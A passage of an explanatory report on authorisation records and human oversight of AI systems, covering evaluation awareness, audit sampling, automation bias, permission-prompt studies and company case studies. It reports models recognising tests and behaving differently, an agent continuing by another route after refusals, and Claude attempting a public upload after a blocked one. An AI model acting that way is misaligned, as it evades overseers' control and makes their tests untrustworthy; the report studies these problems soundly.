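A signed record may give people false reassurance. Mehta and colleagues made this criticism of Canada's algorithmic impact assessment in 2023, warning that it might become a "bureaucratic rubber stamp" that makes a technology look vetted when nobody has examined it. They cited the precedent of US environmental impact statements, which Congress introduced in 1970 and which were meant to make officials weigh a project's effects before deciding on it. According to Mehta and colleagues, the statements ended up as justifications for those effects.

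An authorisation record could also give false assurance, and four signatures under a neat table may be more persuasive than a questionnaire. Its main advantage is that other people can check it against the system's log, though this helps only if somebody does. An official who has to answer whether an algorithm will be "difficult to interpret or explain" can only offer an opinion. But if a company has capped an agent at 400 messages a day and the log shows 900 in one day, the control has failed.

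Without an authorisation record, managers would still take false comfort from test scores. OpenAI evidently saw this danger with GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the system card, it expanded the limitations section to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A signature is less misleading if it covers no more than the evidence supports. De La Cruz and colleagues match claims to five levels of evidence. Tests of the software package show only that the design is technically plausible. An offline benchmark can show that it beats the alternatives on controlled tasks, and replays of closed cases or staged attacks can show that it finds what it should. A pilot in which analysts supervise everything can show that they find it useful. Only limited use in production can show that it runs safely, reliably and affordably, and only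 within that organisation. A manager whose strongest evidence is an offline benchmark should authorise a pilot at most.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make test results unreliable. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, developers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool that measures both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is.

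Developers have been reporting for more than a year that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of scenarios, involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models. It also found that Mythos 5 did not always voice them, so counting the remarks in a transcript underestimates how often a model suspects a test.

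Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a news site. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model.

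It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this gap, because an obviously staged hazard may both arouse suspicion and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a simulated test and poured after guessing that the testers probably wanted it to.

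Experiments that directly manipulate awareness also produce conflicting results. In the studies that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often some models acted covertly, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which investigates 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

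Evaluation awareness is a serious objection to tests of what a model chooses to do, but it barely applies to tests of the software around the model, because a payments system with a £50 cap cannot recognise an audit and behave better during it. A company deciding how much authority to grant therefore has reason to rely more on enforced limits and less on a model's good record in tests.

More realistic tests help too. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results. The best evidence comes from real cases the agent has handled, and a company can collect it safely only by starting with decisions whose failures it can tolerate.

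Developers also revise their judgements. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Holmström's triggers for reopening a record do not include a developer's reassessment, so a deployer whose approval relied on the earlier rating should add it as a trigger.

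### Whether a safeguard is well designed, and whether it worked

Auditors assess a safeguard's control design and its operating effectiveness separately. Control design covers what the safeguard should prevent, who carries it out, and what evidence it leaves. Operating effectiveness is whether the safeguard worked as designed over a period, as shown by evidence. Similarly, the Forum's profile has separate tests for planned and working controls in sections D and E.

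Suppose the marketplace requires a team leader to approve every refund between £50 and £500. If the agent can avoid this by splitting a refund, the design is poor even if team leaders never miss an approval. Applying the rule to each customer's total fixes the design, but the control may still fail in operation, for example if someone sets the queue to approve everything automatically during a busy weekend and forgets to change it back.

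An auditor can learn a lot about the design by following one refund from claim to payment and looking for ways around the approval. To judge whether the approval works in practice, the auditor needs to test a sample of refunds, and a sample with no failures proves less than people tend to assume.

Let *p* be the true share of refunds that went out without proper approval. If the auditor picks *n* refunds at random from a large number, the chance that all of them are in order is

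(1 − *p*)^*n*

The auditor wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean sample becomes implausible. At 95% confidence, "implausible" means a chance of less than 5%, so the highest rate that the sample cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Refunds checked, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
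|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

When a sample contains no failures, an auditor can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the sample size, which gives 12% for 25 refunds and 5.1% for 59. If 1,000 refunds a month need approval, a sample of 25 with no failures is compatible with about 113 unapproved refunds a month. One failure in 59 raises the upper limit from about 5% to 7.8%, and the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one failure to bring it back below 5%.

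These figures assume that the auditor samples from the payments and looks for the approval behind each one. The auditor should not sample from the log of approvals, because a refund that bypassed the team leader never entered it, and the sample could show no errors even if half the money went out unapproved. The auditor should also sample at random across the whole period, or the sample may miss a weekend with many unapproved refunds. When a class of decisions is small, such as 40 account closures a month, checking them all is simpler.

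How much sampling a control needs depends on who or what carries it out. A fixed rule in software behaves the same way every time, so a few well-chosen tests may be enough, provided nobody has changed the code since. A person's approvals vary, so they need to be sampled. An AI agent's judgements do too, since the same agent may handle two similar complaints differently. The count also starts again when the model is replaced, because 59 clean cases under the old version are not evidence about the new one.

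The formula also applies to pre-release tests. An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 tests may still have an error rate of 3%, which would mean 600 errors a month if it handles 20,000 refunds. Even 3% can be too low if the agent can tell when it is being tested, because the calculation assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as at work.

### Pairing controls with decisions in security operations

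In their study of AI-written security queries, De La Cruz and colleagues pair each technical control with its meaning for managers. Their design puts a "broker", a piece of checking software, between the AI and the company's logs. The AI can propose a query, but the broker decides whether it may run, and sends sensitive ones to a person for approval. Five of their eight pairs are:

| Principle | Technical control | Meaning for managers |
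|---|---|---|
| Brokered execution | The broker checks every query against policy | The AI contributes to a managed process and does not operate independently |
| Approved templates | The AI fills in query templates that engineers have reviewed | Each template has an owner and a version history |
| Least privilege | The broker and the staff get only the read access they need | Adopting AI does not widen anyone's standing access |
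| Time and row limits | Every query has a time window and a maximum number of results | Managers control the cost before the query runs |
| Evidence-bounded claims | Each claim has a level of evidence and a decision attached | A successful trial does not justify use everywhere |

The middle column is a matter for technical assurance, since engineers can test whether the broker rejects a query with no time window. The right-hand column contains decisions that no test could settle, such as how much access staff should have.

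The design also keeps a trail from each request to its result, including who made the request, what the AI proposed, what the broker decided and why, and how the analyst assessed the answer. An auditor can use this trail to distinguish failures that would otherwise look alike. If the AI omits the time window from a query and the broker blocks it, the AI made a mistake but the control worked, whereas if the broker lets the query through, the control failed too. If the broker keeps blocking searches that analysts legitimately need, the policy doesn't fit the work, and someone with authority over it should consider changing it.

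Before a pilot on live data, De La Cruz and colleagues would require at least 95% of the AI's queries to match the structure of the database, and every query to have its time window. They would also require the broker to block every unsafe request that testers plant. If the broker blocked all 25 planted requests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 planted requests, all blocked. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attackers choose requests to get past the broker rather than at random.

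For production use, managers would receive a single file covering both assurance and authorisation, with test results and a sample of the audit log together with a list of who is accountable for what and a statement of the remaining risk. The design has not been through that process yet. De La Cruz and colleagues present it as plausible and ready for controlled evaluation, and do not claim that it improves detection or lowers costs in a working security team.

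## Whether the accountable person has real control

De La Cruz and colleagues propose a file for managers that lists who is accountable for what. Most designs for an authorisation record include something similar, on the theory that people who must answer for an AI system's decisions will take care to prevent bad ones. Naming someone gives a regulator or customer somebody to question, but it prevents bad decisions only if that person could have stopped them.

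### What a name assumes

Suppose an insurer has an AI system that recommends whether to pay each claim, and a claims officer who approves or rejects the recommendations. For the officer's approval to be a real check, four conditions have to hold:

- **Information:** the officer sees the claim and the policy as well as the recommendation.
- **Time:** there is enough of it to read them.
- **Skill:** the officer knows claims work, and the system's usual mistakes, well enough to recognise a bad recommendation.
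- **Power to refuse:** a refusal stops the decision, and the officer does not suffer for it, for instance by missing a daily target.

It is hard to give the accountable person enough information, because some errors do not show in the document under review. Li and colleagues give the example of a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. A manager could have read the report several times without noticing it, because finding it required looking up the judgment.

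As the system's owner, the head of claims sees few individual cases but should be able to lower the system's limits, hire more reviewers or switch it off. If the record names only the officer, it leaves out the person with more control over how the system works.

### Six hundred claims a day

An officer who has to approve 600 claims in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, or 42 with an hour's break. That may be enough time to check that an invoice matches a payment, but it is not enough to read a medical report.

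Spending longer than average on some claims also leaves less time for the rest. If 30 of the 600 claims look odd and the officer spends ten minutes on each, that takes five hours, and the other 570 get 19 seconds each. At five minutes a claim, one officer could review 96 a day, and the insurer would need seven officers to review all 600.

Whoever assigned 600 claims to one officer decided how carefully the insurer reviews them. If someone later discovers a bad denial, the log will show that the officer approved it after 48 seconds, but probably not who set the caseload. An authorisation record can fix this by including the daily limit on cases per reviewer and who approved it.

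### Automation bias

People tend to accept what an automated system recommends and to disregard evidence against it. This tendency, called automation bias, is the main reason to doubt that a reviewer will catch the system's mistakes, even with enough time.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency could avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen relied on human discretion, including Canada's directive, under which a person makes the final decision at the higher levels. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, though they implied that reviewers should be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it and weigh other information.

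Green argued that the research supported none of the three approaches. People in experiments discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more. The power to refuse an algorithm's advice did not reliably help either. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

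That evidence predates today's language models, but newer experiments have had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The drop on the three cases with faulty advice was presumably larger. The doctors had 75 minutes, or over 12 minutes per case, so lack of time does not easily explain the result.

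Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

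Reviewers can fail to correct a biased AI system even when they often reject its advice. In one experiment, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did nothing to filter out the bias, though an auditor might take the 45% rejection rate as a sign of vigorous review. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

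The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but little evidence of how they would respond to a wrong recommendation.

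Laboratory figures probably overstate the problem for professionals who care about the outcome. But the mammogram study is hard to dismiss on those grounds, because it tested radiologists reading mammograms.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Coding agents give a much larger sample of human approvals, because many of them ask before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

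Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An officer who spends 48 seconds on each claim would finish 50 claims in 40 minutes.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

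People did better in two experiments where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and volunteers who saw an ordinary permission prompt refused 45% of those. The experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but people may well look harder when they keep finding problems. In most offices nearly every request is fine, which is closer to Anthropic's set-up.

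A person who checks one part of an AI agent's work carefully may not check the rest as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review alone can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to ensure close review.

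Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

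Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own offices, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, until an automated check stopped it. An officer therefore needs the power to refuse an outcome as well as a particular step.

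### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed it or chose to use it.

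Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the control room and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

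In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who was seen on video glancing down just before the crash. The driver's job was to watch a system that rarely needed help and to react within moments when it did, which people are known to do badly.

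Elish does not claim this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer, partly because months of investigation preceded the publicity. The argument is also about whom the public blames, not who is legally liable, and a few selected accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

Green found the same problem in government. After the Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it anyway, and no detective could have reversed that choice.

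An authorisation record can itself create a moral crumple zone. If it lists the claims officer as "approver" of 600 decisions a day, the insurer has a signed document that makes the officer responsible for every error.

### The case for a single owner

Sharing accountability among everyone who had some control leads to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which each person who contributed to a failure can blame the others. The Therac-25 is a standard example, because so many programmers and executives were involved with the machine that it was hard to say who was responsible for what.

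With a single named owner, an outsider knows whom to ask, and an employee who notices a fault knows whom to tell. The owner also has a personal reason to demand better tests or more reviewers. In an emergency, the owner can order a stop without calling a meeting.

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, illustrates both the case for this rule and a problem with it. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed over control, one pilot pushed the stick forward while another pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing. Clearer command might have helped. But Elish objects that automation has taken over much of the control of aircraft while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

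The two positions are compatible if the owner is senior enough. The insurer can test this by asking whether the proposed owner could lower the system's limits, add reviewers and switch it off without anyone else's permission. If not, the insurer should propose that person's manager as owner and ask again. The officer remains accountable for reviewing honestly within the time allowed, and the owner is accountable for making sure that time is adequate.

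### Reasons the approver can inspect

Even a senior owner may lack the information to say no. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how this information can disappear as it passes up the organisation, even when everyone works competently. An analyst might report with moderate confidence that a supplier is the best choice if demand stays high and one factory stays open. An AI system summarises the report, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executive reads only that the analysis favours this supplier. Hill calls this loss of conditions and doubts "qualification attrition".

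In Hill's account, the executive needs reasons they can inspect, including the important uncertainties, and an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. Someone must also be entitled to demand an explanation afterwards. A record that shows who signed but not which grounds they accepted fails this standard, as does a process in which a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects.

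In Hill's account, executives exercise their authority over routine automated decisions beforehand, when they approve the objectives and thresholds. Hill does not expect them to inspect every output or reconstruct how a model works. If they cannot get an adequate account of the reasons, Hill would rather they make the commitment smaller or easier to reverse than add more documents.

Nobody has tested the paper's theory in a working company. Green's evidence also poses a problem for it, because many of the judges who overrode algorithms badly had full formal power to refuse. Hill acknowledges part of this problem, citing a 2024 synthesis of experiments in which people and AI working together did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. A person therefore needs a real chance to refuse before they can fairly be blamed, but having that chance does not guarantee better decisions.

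### Targeting with Maven

Military targeting is a hard case because a wrong approval can kill people, and nobody can reverse that. Maven is an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

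The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. It also reported that he had said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

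A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each. Ten officers working in parallel around the clock could each have spent over 14 minutes on a target, and staff may have vetted some targets in advance. The pace is not enough to conclude that approval was a formality without knowing how many reviewers there were and how long they took.

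A person can make the final decision without having real control over it. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, an officer who carefully checked a target against the same data would still have approved it. To catch the error, the officer would have needed a recent image or some other source from outside the system, and the authority to delay the strike until it arrived. Delay can sometimes lead to deaths too, so how much time to allow is itself a decision, and whoever made it should answer for it along with the officer who approved the strike.

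### Remedies for routine approval

Giving reviewers better information has the most direct experimental support. Hossain and colleagues studied cases in which each step looks harmless but the sequence breaks an instruction. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent might later ask to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. In the experiment, 80 volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 960 decisions.

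| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

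Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests were approved.

Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

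The evidence for fewer checkpoints is mixed. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. But they may be rejecting plans because of taste, so the difference does not show that they catch more dangers. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who approved everything one at a time. Most of the group's rules only required the agent to ask, and the group usually approved those requests.

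In a third group in the same experiment, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 54%. Removing checkpoints therefore seems to weaken control less when they cover only harmless actions, although the third group's advantage over the group with standing rules was not statistically reliable.

Planted cases with known answers are a good way to measure a reviewer. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other, and planted cases test whether that review works in practice. The insurer could add 20 false recommendations a month to the officer's queue and block them from taking effect. If the officer caught 15, the true detection rate would probably lie between 51% and 91%, so a precise figure would take several months. Anthropic's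 study shows that the method can expose a serious weakness. None of these experiments tested whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful.

There is only indirect evidence that rotating reviewers helps. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that people tire or form a habit, but the study did not test whether a break or a fresh reviewer would reverse the fall. Even if a break or a fresh reviewer did help, the share might return only to 17%, and reviewers would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

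The rate at which people overrule the system is easy to track, but it doesn't show whether they are catching its errors. Suppose the insurer's system is wrong on 12 of the 600 claims. One officer finds and overrules all 12. Another overrules 12 claims at random and catches only 0.24 errors on average. Both have overruled 2% of claims. Planted cases would reveal the difference, since the first officer would catch nearly all of them and the second almost none. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, but setting a target for it would encourage officers to reject good recommendations.

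If reviewers keep missing planted errors, the insurer may do better to let software handle the routine checks. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to its testers. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' prompts cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% when it was used to block actions. But Anthropic's check still let 116 commands through, and the company advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

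The officer could then review each remaining claim properly. At ten minutes per claim, one officer can review 48 a day, so the software would have to clear the other 552, and the head of claims would have to answer for any errors in those.

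## How companies and AI laboratories use authorisation records

An owner such as the insurer's head of claims depends on colleagues, and often an outside supplier, to build the system, protect it from attack and report its mistakes. Singapore's IMDA suggests how to divide these duties among four groups within an organisation. The last column applies the suggestions to the marketplace's refund agent.

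| Group | Main duties | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers, such as board members and department heads | Set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the escalation process | Decide that an agent may pay refunds, and which customer records it may read |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Build the £50 limit and check that it works |
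| Security staff | Set baseline protections, model threats and stage attacks | Try to trick the agent into paying £400 |
| Users | Attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults promptly | Report that the agent has paid the wrong customer |

This is only an illustration, and a company that copied it would have gaps to fill. IMDA expects organisations to judge whether the risk left after all precautions is tolerable, but does not assign that judgement to any of the four groups. The people who built the agent also do all the testing except the security checks.

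PwC Singapore filled the first gap by assigning a single "use case owner" to its agents, which draft research and analysis for internal reports. The owner confirms that the business needs the agents and remains accountable for their use and for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI team builds the agents and manages model changes, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The risk team's role resembles that of the World Economic Forum's risk owner, but PwC says the team gives support and advice, not approval.

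Suppliers are harder to include because a deployer cannot give them orders. IMDA advises settling security, performance and data protection in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. It also recommends asking for features that let the deployer keep control, such as narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If the supplier offers none of these, the deployer can choose another supplier or withhold sensitive data from the product. The drug company MSD goes further: by default, it confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software.

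### Tencent's checkpoints for code changes

The May 2026 version of the framework added case studies, which are among the more detailed public accounts of how companies limit their agents. One covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent and used by its own engineers. It can plan, write, test and deploy code. By default, the user has to approve most of its actions other than reading.

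| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or list a folder | No approval | Not applicable |
| Edit a file | The user approves | Until the session ends |
| Run a shell command (a direct instruction to the operating system) | The user approves | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | The user approves | Not stated |
| Use an external tool | Rules allow it, forbid it or make the agent ask, with a trust check for a newly connected tool server | Depends on the rule |

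Permanent approval for shell commands is defensible if it covers a single harmless command, such as one that runs the tests. Otherwise it looks lax compared with session-long approval for edits, since one command can delete a whole folder. Tencent also has software that can prompt for approval again when a command changes, for example if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file.

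A project can have a default permission level to spare people from constant prompts, and either the user or the organisation can set it. If the user sets it, the same person grants the authority and approves individual actions. For projects that involve passwords or live systems, the organisation would do better to set the level itself.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the command backs up a database. The explanation gives the location of the copy and describes the backup as "a read-only operation" that will not change the original. That is true of the database, but the command also creates a second copy of the data, and a careful approver would want to know who can open the backup folder.

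Tencent reports no results. Useful results would include how often engineers refuse a command and how many planted dangerous commands the engineers and the monitoring software catch.

### GovTech's phased rollout

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, limited who could use its coding agents, with which tools and on which systems. It introduced Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. They could not use MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to outside tools and data.

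During this phase GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, tried out a procedure for connecting to approved MCP servers, and staged attacks on its safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case study, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the new tool connections first, starting with the design program Figma. Introducing new users and new tools separately makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause.

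GovTech also loosened some controls after hearing from users. To reduce the burden of approving commands, it let users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking. Developers had found the first MCP procedure cumbersome, so GovTech replaced the local set-up with the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. Both changes are reasonable, but the first gives the agents more autonomy and the second makes a safeguard depend on suppliers. Under Holmström's contract, either change would probably reopen the record.

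The case study reports these lessons without figures. It omits the number of incidents in the first phase and the standard for moving to the second. A phased rollout needs such a standard, because otherwise the agents' authority grows on schedule even if a phase goes badly.

### A payroll agent with a monthly mandate

Among IMDA's cases, the payroll agent at Terminal 3 comes closest to having an authorisation record that software enforces. Terminal 3 is a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure. Before each month's payroll, the company's human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may access, the government-mandated contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any action the credential doesn't permit and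 logs the attempt. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank details.

The credential has a human approver, a scope and a cap, and it expires after one payroll cycle. Its weakness is the cap, which is base salary plus a margin. With base salaries of $1 million and a 5% margin, the agent could overpay staff by $50,000 before the cap stopped it. The cap also would not catch an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another, so other checks have to catch such errors.

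The case studies that report results mostly report savings in money or time. Dayos, a software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30%, and leaves the riskiest 10% to people. Cyber Sierra says its agent cut the time to fill in a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company gives an error rate. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the update, nevertheless calls the deployments successful.

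An error rate would matter at Dayos because, if the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back but cannot undo whatever the impostor has read in the meantime. Dayos fully automates password resets because they are reversible, and concludes that mistakes there do no lasting damage. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks, a considerable difference if an impostor has access to an account.

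### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Companies that want a more general framework often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to manage AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities and make sure people know them. The organisation assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, then plans how to treat the risks. Designated managers must approve that plan and accept the remaining risk, a step that Singapore's division of duties assigns to no one. An annex lists controls, including ones for AI roles, intended use and the division of responsibility with suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control if it records why.

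An authorisation record would be a natural way to meet several of these requirements, but the standard does not prescribe one. The marketplace could probably comply with a general plan for payment errors that left out both the £50 limit and the finance director who set it.

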